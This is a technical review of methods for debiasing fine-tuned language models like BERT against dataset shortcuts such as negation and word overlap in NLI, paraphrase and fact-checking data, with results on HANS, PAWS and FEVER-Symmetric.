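# Debiasing natural language models when the shortcut is unknown

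## Shortcuts in text datasets and how debiasing works when the shortcut is known

Debiasing a language model means training it to rely less on shortcuts. A shortcut, also called a "dataset bias" or "spurious correlation", is a feature of the text that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. Developers usually adapt a general language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples. If most examples with some surface feature carry the same label, the model can reach high accuracy from that feature alone, and it then fails on text where the feature no longer predicts the label. The first debiasing methods needed a researcher to find and describe the shortcut beforehand. Later methods try to work without this description, but they use the same datasets and mostly the same loss functions, so this report covers the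 older methods first.

### Two shortcuts in natural language inference

Most of the experiments concern natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral, and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction.

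The usual training set is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), which has 392,702 training pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from existing text, such as government reports, fiction and telephone transcripts, and had crowd workers write three hypotheses for each: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect.

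That procedure produced the negation shortcut, because a quick way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one. Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the hypothesis are strong signs of contradiction. They also trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled about 53% of MNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. The correct label depends on how the premise and hypothesis relate, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should not score that far above the baseline.

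The other shortcut is word overlap, which signals entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, illustrate it with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The same check gives the wrong answer for the hypothesis "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MNLI training data, they counted 2,158 cases that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them with a second crude rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

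A biased example is a training example that a model can answer correctly using only the shortcut, and a counterexample is one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Training sets and challenge sets

Accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution accuracy) does little to expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works on that data too. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, on which a particular known shortcut fails.

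The challenge set for word overlap in NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from templates. Every hypothesis is made of words from its premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that much of the later work uses as its main model. All four nearly always answered "entailment". On pairs where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, and BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Always answering "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so an overall score in the low sixties is only a little above that baseline.

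The task in Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. About 63% of the pairs do not, according to *GLUE* (2018), which introduced a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks. Word overlap is a shortcut here too. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that only about 1,000 QQP pairs have exactly the same words in both questions, and that 80% of those are paraphrases. Its challenge set, also called PAWS, swaps words to make more pairs that share the same words but often differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs that come from Quora. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would have done about as well.

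*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences. A model must decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The alterations left wording that helps predict the label without the evidence. In the training set, for example, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for a constant answer.

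They then built FEVER-Symmetric. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that have the same relation but state contrary facts, then also paired each claim with the other's evidence. Each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a model can't predict the label from the claim's wording alone. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the ordinary pairs to 58.3% on the generated ones.

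### Building a model of the shortcut

Deleting shortcut words doesn't solve the problem, because a word like "never" is a shortcut to contradiction but also carries meaning that the task requires. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, therefore define dataset bias as a difference in the probability of a label given the biased features between the training data and the data the model is later used on, even though the features may be equally common in both.

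Bias-aware debiasing starts from a known shortcut and changes how much the main model learns from each example, without changing the text. A researcher first trains a biased model, a classifier whose input contains the shortcut and as little else as possible. The main model then trains on the full text, learning less from the examples that the biased model gets right. The researcher uses only the main model at test time.

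*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a linear classifier with five input features for HANS. Three describe overlap directly: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, and what percentage do. The other two, an average and a maximum, measure how far apart the two sentences' words are as word vectors. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) targets give-away words by training the biased model on the hypothesis alone, or on the claim alone for FEVER. This requires less knowledge than listing suspicious words, but someone still has to know which half of the input contains the cue.

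### Three debiasing losses

Three ways of using the biased model are common in the literature. In what follows, $b_k$ is the probability that the biased model assigns to label $k$, $p_k$ is the main model's probability for that label, and $c$ is the correct label. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_c$.

Example reweighting multiplies that loss by one minus the biased model's probability on the correct label:

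$$L = -(1-b_c)\,\log p_c$$

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales the results so that they sum to one, and applies the cross-entropy loss to this combined prediction:

$$L = -\log \frac{p_c\, b_c}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}$$

The updates considered here change only the main model. Clark and colleagues justify the product by assuming that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. The correct probabilities then factor into one part from the shortcut and another from everything else, with a correction for how common each label is. The biased model already supplies the first part, so the main model is left to learn the second.

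Confidence regularisation comes from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*. It needs a third model, a "teacher" with the same architecture as the main model, which they train in the ordinary way on the whole dataset. They then flatten the teacher's probabilities $t_k$ according to how well the biased model does on the example, and train the main model to match the flattened version $s_k$:

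$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_c}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_c}}, \qquad L = -\sum_k s_k \log p_k$$

The target approaches equal probability for every label as $b_c$ approaches 1, and stays close to the teacher's output when $b_c$ is near 0. The main model therefore learns to make less confident predictions on biased examples, but it still trains on them, and the teacher's preferred label keeps the highest target probability unless $b_c$ is exactly 1.

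### A worked example

At the start of training, the main model gives each of an example's three possible labels a probability of 1/3. The correct logit is the raw score from which the model computes the probability of the correct label. The size of the gradient on this logit determines how strongly a training step pushes the score upward.

Under ordinary training, the size of the push is $1-p_c$, or 0.67, whatever the biased model predicts. Under product of experts, it is one minus the combined probability of the correct label, which follows from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' gradient formula. Because the main model gives every label 1/3, the combined prediction equals the biased model's. The size is therefore 0.05 if the biased model gives the correct label 0.95, and 0.98 if it gives 0.02. The table adds the other two losses, with a teacher that gives the correct label 0.90 and each wrong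 label 0.05.

| Loss | Biased example ($b_c$ = 0.95) | Counterexample ($b_c$ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Example reweighting | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Product of experts | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.03 | 0.56 |

At this stage, reweighting and product of experts favour the counterexample by the same ratio, roughly twenty to one, but they differ later in training. Suppose the main model now gives the counterexample's correct label a probability of 0.90 and each of the other two 0.05, while the biased model still gives one wrong label 0.96. Ordinary training and reweighting both produce a gradient of about 0.10 in size. Product of experts produces one of 0.73, because the combined prediction gives the correct label only 0.27. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect with two labels. When the biased model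 is confidently wrong, the main model still receives gradient even if its own answer is right.

He et al. show that if the biased model is certain and correct, the product-of-experts gradient is zero, so the main model learns nothing from the example. If the biased model assigns equal probability to every label, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

### What the losses achieve, and where they fail

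On HANS, Clark and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2% with reweighting and to 67.9% with product of experts. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5% and 83.0%, respectively. Some loss is expected because the shortcut helps on MNLI and down-weighting the biased examples shrinks the effective training set. Confidence regularisation largely avoids this loss. Utama and colleagues report that it raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MNLI accuracy unchanged at 84.3%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used product of experts to raise accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3%, with no loss on ordinary FEVER data. Even so, a model that scores 69% on HANS, where a constant answer scores 50%, still makes many overlap errors.

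Synthetic shortcuts show more clearly where each loss fails. In one test, Clark and colleagues prefixed each MNLI hypothesis with a token that almost always ruled out one of the three labels. The biased model could then give the correct label a probability of at most about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were almost equal and reweighting had little effect on training. When the token was randomised at test time, an undebiased model scored 68.1%, reweighting 70.4%, product of experts 77.3%, and a model trained with random tokens 78.9%.

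Product of experts did badly when they broke its independence assumption. They added another token that marked whether the shortcut was reliable, and gave it only to the main model. On examples where the shortcut was random, the main model learned to cancel the biased model's contribution. Used alone on those examples, it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the shortcut pointed to, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33%. To fix this, they learned a factor that controls how much the biased model counts on each example. On several datasets, the factor drifted towards zero, which switches the debiasing off, unless they added a penalty. They chose the penalty's strength on the test set.

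### Group labels and worst-group accuracy

A parallel line of work uses group labels, which record each example's combination of label and shortcut feature. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) splits MNLI into six groups by crossing the three labels with whether the hypothesis contains any of four negation words. The smallest group, entailments with a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples in the paper's training split. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral examples with a negation.

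Their training method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of the worst group in place of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\,[\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\,]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $\hat P_g$ for the training examples of group $g$. Training BERT to convergence with group DRO hardly helped, giving a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% against 65.7% for ordinary training. A large network can fit every training example, including those in rare groups, so ordinary training already brings the worst group's training loss near zero. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after three epochs (passes through the data), worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ordinary training, while average accuracy was 81.4% and 82.8% respectively. Group DRO therefore depends on regularisation,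 such as early stopping, as well as on group labels, and someone must know the shortcut to assign those labels.

### What makes a shortcut unknown

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, call a bias unknown when the available information about its features is not precise enough for existing debiasing methods to identify the biased examples. By this definition, a researcher may be right to strongly suspect that a crowdsourced dataset contains shortcuts, but the shortcuts remain unknown unless someone can describe them well enough to build the biased model.

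How precisely the shortcut is described affects the results. Clark and colleagues tested two biased models on a question-answering challenge set that plants distracting sentences in the passage. Both models scored sentences by the words they share with the question. Product of experts with the simpler model raised the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) from 42.5 to 44.4. The refined model ignored pronouns and numbers, because the planted sentences never share those with the question, and raised the score to 47.2. Group DRO tolerated a rougher description in an image task where hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut. Given lipstick in place of gender, plus four irrelevant attributes, it still reached 78.9% on the worst group, compared with 86.7% with the true attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training. When the shortcut is unknown, even an approximate description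 is unavailable, so the biased model has to come from somewhere else. Most methods use a deliberately weak model trained on the task itself.

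## An undertrained copy of the model as the bias detector

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues propose self-debiasing, which uses an undertrained copy of the main model as the weak model. They fine-tune a copy of BERT on a random sample of at most 2,000 training examples and treat the examples it confidently gets right as the ones a shortcut solves. This copy then replaces the hand-built biased model in example reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularisation. The method relies on a large pretrained model learning shortcuts early in fine-tuning. Shortcuts tend to be simple surface patterns, which such a model tends to pick up first when fine-tuned on little data. If that is right, there is a stage at which the model has learned the shortcut and not much else.

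### A shortcut planted in MNLI

To test this, they planted a shortcut in MNLI by putting a number in front of the hypothesis in 30% of the training examples, with 0 standing for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. They made four versions of the dataset, in which the number matches the true label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the examples that have one. The hypothesis "Jobs never held onto an idea for long" contradicts its premise, so with a 0 in front it is a biased example and with a 1 it is a counterexample.

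They also made two test sets in which every example has a code that always indicates the right answer in the first set and a wrong answer in the second. The sentences are otherwise the same, so any gap in accuracy comes from the code. A model that answered from the code alone would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second.

Early in training, BERT did almost exactly that. After seeing a small fraction of the data, it reached 100% accuracy where the code was right and fell to nearly 0% where the code was wrong. This happened in all four versions, most clearly when the code was most reliable. BERT partly recovered with further training, and its final accuracies were:

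| Codes that match the label in training | Test items without a code | Code always right | Code always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.6 | 97.1 | 61.7 |
| 80% | 83.7 | 95.3 | 70.4 |
| 70% | 83.9 | 92.8 | 75.5 |
| 60% | 84.1 | 90.9 | 78.5 |

Accuracy on items without a code hardly changes, so testing on ordinary MNLI data would not reveal the problem. In the 90% version, BERT still scored 22 points lower on wrongly coded items than on uncoded ones, even though the training data contains nearly 12,000 counterexamples.

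The code is much easier to learn than a natural shortcut, though. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted the MNLI examples with full word overlap and got nearly the same totals as McCoy and colleagues. Full overlap predicts the right label about 90% of the time, like the most reliable code, but it occurs in only 0.6% of examples. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about twelve such pairs, roughly one of them a counterexample, compared with 600 coded examples in the synthetic data. A proxy model that learns the overlap shortcut from a sample this small must learn it mostly from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

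### Why an early checkpoint is not enough

The obvious proxy model is an early checkpoint, a copy of the main model saved shortly after training begins. Utama and colleagues examined a BERT model trained for one pass over 5,000 of the synthetic examples. It was right on 93% of the correctly coded test items and 5% of the wrongly coded ones, so its answers closely followed the code. But it gave most of its predicted labels a probability of only about 0.4, compared with 0.33 for an even split between three labels.

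This matters because the debiasing losses use the proxy model's probabilities. Suppose the proxy model gives its predicted label 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. Example reweighting then gives a biased example a weight of 0.6 and a counterexample a weight of 0.7, so the main model learns from both almost equally. If the proxy model followed the code just as closely but gave its predicted label 0.95, the weights would be 0.05 and about 0.98.

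Training on 2,000 examples for three epochs produced a confident proxy model, with 98% accuracy on correctly coded items and 8% on wrongly coded ones. This run processed 6,000 examples in total, close to the 5,000 in the other case, so the difference probably comes from repeating the same small sample until the model fits it closely.

On test items without a code, the single-epoch model was 40% accurate and the three-epoch model was 61% accurate. The single-epoch model had learned almost nothing but the code. Shortcuts in real data are weaker, so a model trained that briefly might not have learned them yet. The three-epoch model's higher accuracy is also a problem, because it could come from MNLI's natural shortcuts or from starting to learn the task, and the debiasing losses treat the two the same way.

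### The selection rules

On real data there are no test sets with right and wrong codes, so Utama and colleagues choose the sample size and number of epochs by two rules that need only the training data:

1. The proxy model's accuracy on training examples outside its own sample should be around 60% to 70%.
2. More than 90% of its predictions should have a probability above 0.9.

They tried 20 combinations of sample size, from 500 to 2,000 examples, and training length, from one to five epochs. They chose 2,000 examples and three epochs for MNLI, 500 and five for FEVER, and 500 and four for QQP. The proxy model then scores the training examples outside its sample. Scores on the sample would mean little, since a model that has trained on an example several times may be confident about it with or without a shortcut.

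Together, the rules have a large effect on the main model's training. If the proxy model is right at least 60% of the time and fewer than 10% of its predictions are unconfident, it is right and confident on more than half the examples. Example reweighting gives each of those examples a weight below 0.1. On MNLI, this means roughly 200,000 examples contribute very little to training.

The accuracy range is also a weaker check on QQP than on MNLI. On MNLI, a constant answer scores about 35%, so a proxy model at 60% to 70% has learned something. On QQP, about 63% of the pairs are not paraphrases, so a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" with high confidence would pass both rules without having learned any shortcut. The QQP results below suggest that this did not happen.

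The final scores depend on the settings. In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) report that changing the settings of four earlier methods, including this one, produced variances in performance between 1.10 and 8.80.

### What the proxy model picks up

A proxy model trained on 2,000 random examples could depend heavily on which 2,000 it gets. To check, Utama and colleagues trained ten on MNLI with different samples and starting weights. They split the MNLI development set (labelled data held out from training) using two simple hand-built models, one given word-overlap features and the other only the hypothesis. For each shortcut, they counted the examples that the corresponding simple model got right as easy and the rest as hard.

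| Part of the MNLI development set | Accuracy of the proxy models |
|---|---|
| All examples | 61–65% |
| Easy from word overlap | 79–85% |
| Hard from word overlap | 56–59% |
| Easy from the hypothesis alone | 72–77% |
| Hard from the hypothesis alone | 48–50% |

The ranges are narrow, and the proxy models do much better on the easy examples in both splits, so they seem to learn both shortcuts at once. One run failed to train and stayed at 33%, the level of random guessing. The paper suggests that this run's sample may have contained too few biased examples. Such a failure is easy to notice and can be fixed by drawing another sample.

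The accuracy on the hard examples is less reassuring. The proxy model scores 56% to 59% where the overlap model fails, compared with 8% on the synthetic data where the code was wrong. Some of the hard examples may contain other shortcuts, and some may have no overlap cue at all rather than a misleading one. But some of the success probably comes from the model starting to learn real inference, and debiasing then pushes the main model away from that too. The test also covers only shortcuts that were already known, so we can't tell from it whether the proxy models detect any others.

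Jeon and colleagues give one reason why the separation is imperfect. On MNLI and FEVER, they compared a model trained on all the labels at once with models trained on yes-or-no questions such as "contradiction or not". The model trained on all the labels gained confidence more slowly on biased examples and sooner on counterexamples. Both differences make it a worse bias detector, and Utama and colleagues train their MNLI proxy model on all the labels at once.

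### Annealing

Because the proxy model picks up several shortcuts, debiasing down-weights more examples and leaves the main model with less to learn from. Utama and colleagues therefore weaken the proxy model's influence gradually during training, which they call annealing. At training step $t$ out of $T$, they replace its probabilities $b_k$ with

$$b_k^{(t)} = \frac{b_k^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - t\,\frac{1-a}{T}$$

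The exponent $\alpha_t$ starts at 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and decreases linearly to a minimum $a$ at the end of training. A smaller exponent brings the probabilities closer together. If the exponent is 0, they are all equal and the main model trains as usual.

In the earlier worked example, where the probabilities are 0.95 for the biased example and 0.02 for the counterexample, reweighting initially gives the counterexample about 20 times as much weight as the biased example. The ratio falls to about 10 when the exponent reaches 0.8, about 5 at 0.6 and 1 at 0. The main experiments use $a = 0.8$ for every task.

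Utama and colleagues tested example reweighting on QQP with $a$ set to 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Scores on PAWS fell as $a$ fell. The trade-off with in-distribution performance was still reasonable at 0.6, but at 0 the model performed at the level of plain BERT. With $a$ at 0, the exponent reaches 0 only at the end of training, so the main model learned the shortcut even though the biased examples were at least partly down-weighted for most of training. They conclude that models can pick up shortcuts even late in training, and they advise keeping $a$ at moderate values such as 0.6 or 0.8.

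Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, question the confidence rule. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 90% of the predictions made with a probability of 0.9 are correct. The selection rules exclude such a model, because they require one whose confidence is mostly above 0.9 but which is right only 60% to 70% of the time. Xiong and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with two labels, that once the biased model's calibration error passes a threshold, further error makes the debiased model worse.

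They rebuilt the proxy model on MNLI and trained BERT with product of experts. HANS accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.0%, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.7%, which closely reproduces the original result. They then corrected the proxy model's probabilities before debiasing. One correction, temperature scaling, raises all the probabilities to a single power and rescales them, as annealing does, but the power is fitted once to the data and then stays fixed. Temperature scaling brought MNLI accuracy to 82.1% and HANS accuracy to 69.9%. A more flexible correction brought them to 82.3% and 70.7%.

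The MNLI gain is well outside the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points), but the HANS gain is not (2.4 points over five runs for the uncorrected score). Overconfidence therefore clearly lowers in-distribution accuracy, while its effect on the shortcut is less certain. Good calibration is also not enough to make a model useful for reweighting. The single-epoch model was roughly calibrated on uncoded items, where it was right about 40% of the time with a probability of about 0.4, but it would have been nearly useless for this purpose.

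### Results on the three tasks

The next table shows accuracy for plain BERT and for the three losses with the proxy model, averaged over five runs. In cells with two figures, the first is without annealing and the second is with it.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 |
| Example reweighting | 81.4 / 82.3 | 68.6 / 69.7 | 87.2 / 87.1 | 65.6 / 65.5 |
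| Product of experts | 80.7 / 81.9 | 68.5 / 66.8 | 85.4 / 85.9 | 65.3 / 65.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 83.9 / 84.3 | 67.7 / 67.1 | 87.9 / 87.6 | 66.1 / 66.0 |

Accuracy on HANS rises by five to eight points. Reweighting and product of experts lower MNLI accuracy by two to four points, and annealing recovers about one of them. Confidence regularisation loses almost no accuracy on MNLI, as with a hand-built biased model. On FEVER-Symmetric, accuracy rises by only two to three points. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER data mostly rises too, which is odd because the method discards useful cues. Xiong and colleagues point out that the FEVER development set has a different mix of labels from the training set, which may explain part of the rise.

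Accuracy on HANS varies widely between types of sentence. One type pairs "The doctor near the actor danced" with "The actor danced", which copies an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it. Plain BERT got 7.4% of these non-entailments right, and product of experts without annealing raised this to 42.2%. For pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", accuracy rose from 14.5% to 49.8%. The debiased model still got more than half of each type wrong. It also became worse at recognising true entailments, with accuracy falling from 96.0% to 77.0% where the hypothesis only rearranges words from the premise.

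For QQP and PAWS, Utama and colleagues report separate F1 scores for duplicate pairs (paraphrases) and non-duplicate pairs. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of its true cases that the model identifies.

| Training | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 87.9 | 92.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
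| Example reweighting | 75.7 / 79.4 | 86.7 / 88.6 | 43.7 / 46.4 | 69.9 / 61.8 |
| Product of experts | 77.4 / 80.7 | 87.7 / 89.3 | 44.1 / 47.4 | 69.4 / 59.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 83.9 / 85.0 | 90.6 / 91.3 | 49.2 / 48.8 | 33.1 / 28.7 |

The paper's most striking result is that reweighting raises the score on PAWS non-duplicates by 52 points. It also lowers the score on QQP duplicates by 12 points and on PAWS duplicates by five. The reweighted model relies less on matching words, so it misses more real duplicates, which often share words.

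A gain of 52 points on one label also overstates the progress. Most PAWS pairs are not duplicates, so always answering "not a duplicate" would give an F1 score of a little over 80 on that label and an overall accuracy of about 70%. Jeon and colleagues list overall PAWS accuracy for self-debiased models as 57.4% with reweighting, 56.3% with product of experts and 43.0% with confidence regularisation, compared with 33.5% for plain BERT. On QQP itself, reweighting lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 85.2%. The method makes BERT much less likely to treat matching words as proof of a paraphrase, but BERT remains poor at identifying which PAWS pairs are paraphrases.

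### BERT-era results

These figures all come from BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, and some of the weakness they measure comes from how researchers usually trained it. Studies that fine-tune BERT on MNLI and test it on HANS generally train for about three epochs. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also trains for three, but notes that training beyond ten epochs significantly improves HANS accuracy in all its settings. This fits the synthetic experiment, where BERT learned the shortcut first and part of the correction later.

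On MNLI, Utama and colleagues trained plain BERT for three epochs but used five for product of experts and confidence regularisation, so longer training may account for some of those two methods' gains in HANS accuracy over plain BERT. It is unlikely to account for most of them, because example reweighting improved accuracy by about as much with only three epochs.

Newer models do better on HANS without fine-tuning on MNLI. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, prompted three open-weight models to do the task. Qwen3-235B, the largest, scored 76.2% on HANS, and 79.8% with three worked examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.5% and 69.9%, about the same as debiased BERT. Because these models weren't fine-tuned on MNLI for the test, the scores don't show whether self-debiasing would help if they were. But a HANS score in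 the high sixties is no longer high. The tendency behind the shortcut also remains. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 MNLI pairs with very similar premises and hypotheses, it answered "entailment" for 40.7% of them, although only a third were entailments.

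## A much smaller model as the bias detector

A proxy model can also be weak because it is small. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh and colleagues fine-tune a BERT model with about 4 million parameters on the whole training set. They then freeze it and train BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, in a product of experts with it. In concurrent work, Utama and colleagues keep the proxy model at full size and restrict its training data instead.

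The small model, TinyBERT, has two layers, while BERT-base has twelve. After three epochs on MNLI, TinyBERT is 67% accurate, compared with 84% for BERT-base. The method assumes that a network this small can't learn much real inference, so most of its accuracy must come from shortcuts. The method doesn't require choosing a sample size, but it does require choosing the size of the small model, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

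### Three gradient regimes

Sanh and colleagues analyse the loss for a task with two labels. Let $m$ be the main model's logit for the correct label and $w$ the proxy model's, with positive values meaning a right answer. Product of experts adds the two logits, so the loss and the size of the push on $m$ are

$$L = \log\left(1+e^{-(m+w)}\right), \qquad \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,m+w}}$$

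The proxy model is frozen, so $w$ is a constant for each example. The table shows the push for three values of $w$, first when the main model is undecided and then when it is confidently right.

| Proxy model | Main model undecided ($m$ = 0) | Main model confidently right ($m$ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and wrong ($w$ = −5) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Uncertain ($w$ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Certain and right ($w$ = 5) | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

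As with a hand-built biased model, the main model learns almost nothing from examples that the proxy model confidently gets right. It keeps learning from examples that the proxy confidently gets wrong, because it has to outweigh the proxy's mistake.

The method needs examples on which the proxy model is certain and wrong, and MNLI has many, but some of them are probably labelling errors. Sanh and colleagues placed 10,000 examples of each kind on a "data map", which sorts training examples by how a model's confidence in the correct label changes during training. The certain-and-wrong examples fell in the region that is hardest to learn, where earlier work had found a significant proportion of wrong labels. Product of experts gives the most weight to the certain-and-wrong examples, including any that are mislabelled.

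### What the small model learns

To see which shortcuts TinyBERT uses, Sanh and colleagues read the 1,000 MNLI training examples on which it was most confidently wrong. It labeled 46% of them as contradictions, and nearly all of those (43% of the 1,000) had a negation word in the hypothesis. For example, it predicted a contradiction between a premise describing Jon standing in silence and the hypothesis "Jon didn't say anything". It labeled 51% as entailments, and in most of those (again 43% of the 1,000) the two sentences shared at least five words. In one case, it predicted that a sentence about conservatives entails the same sentence about Democrats.

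Negation is much less common in the data as a whole. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) found a negation word in the hypothesis of about 63,000 MNLI training examples, or 16%. The overlap figure is harder to interpret, because a long premise can easily share five words with its hypothesis and there is no comparable count for the whole dataset. HANS gives better evidence for the overlap shortcut. TinyBERT got 99.8% of the entailments right but only 0.4% of the non-entailments, so it answered "entailment" almost every time.

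Like Utama and colleagues' tests, this mostly confirms known shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues did notice that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led TinyBERT to predict contradiction, but left that for future work.

### A planted code with few counterexamples

They also planted a number code like Utama and colleagues', but put it before every hypothesis in a set of 20,000 MNLI examples. The code indicated the true label with probability $p$. They trained both models on these examples, then tested them on items where the code did not help.

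TinyBERT's test accuracy fell quickly as $p$ rose, reaching 0% at $p$ = 0.9. The paper describes the test codes as random, but a model that follows a random code is right a third of the time, so a score of 0% implies that the codes were almost always wrong. Either way, TinyBERT had learned to rely almost entirely on the code. Once $p$ reached 0.6, BERT-base trained with product of experts lost accuracy more slowly than BERT-base trained normally.

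As $p$ approached 1, the debiased model's accuracy dropped too. There are about 2,000 counterexamples at $p$ = 0.9 and about 200 at 0.99. TinyBERT classifies nearly everything else correctly and with high confidence, so the main model has to learn inference from the few examples that remain. With no counterexamples, TinyBERT makes no mistakes for the main model to learn from, and nothing in the training data shows that relying on the code is wrong.

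### Results on the challenge sets

The next table gives accuracy averaged over six runs. "MNLI-hard" contains test examples that a classifier given only the hypothesis gets wrong. For the last row, the loss also includes ordinary cross-entropy.

| Model | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT-base | 84.5 | 77.0 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 85.6 | 55.1 |
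| TinyBERT alone | 66.9 | 46.7 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 69.4 | 43.1 |
| Product of experts | 81.4 | 76.5 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Product of experts + cross-entropy | 83.3 | 77.6 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 85.3 | 57.9 |

Product of experts more than doubles accuracy on HANS non-entailments, from 26.7% to 56.4%. Part of this gain comes from answering "entailment" less often overall, since accuracy on true entailments falls by 17 points. Overall HANS accuracy rises from 62.4% to 68.8%. Accuracy on the hardest non-entailments, where the hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise, rises from 10.0% to 35.7% but remains low.

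Negation accounts for nearly half of TinyBERT's most confident errors, but debiasing does not improve accuracy on MNLI-hard. Accuracy falls by half a point there and by about three points on MNLI as a whole, which suggests that the debiased model relies less on cues in the hypothesis but is no better at the examples where those cues fail.

*Guide the Learner* (Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2023) reran the method and got similar results. Product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 68.0% and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.7% to 81.1%. It also raised FEVER-Symmetric accuracy from 56.5% to 62.7%, with a standard deviation of three points.

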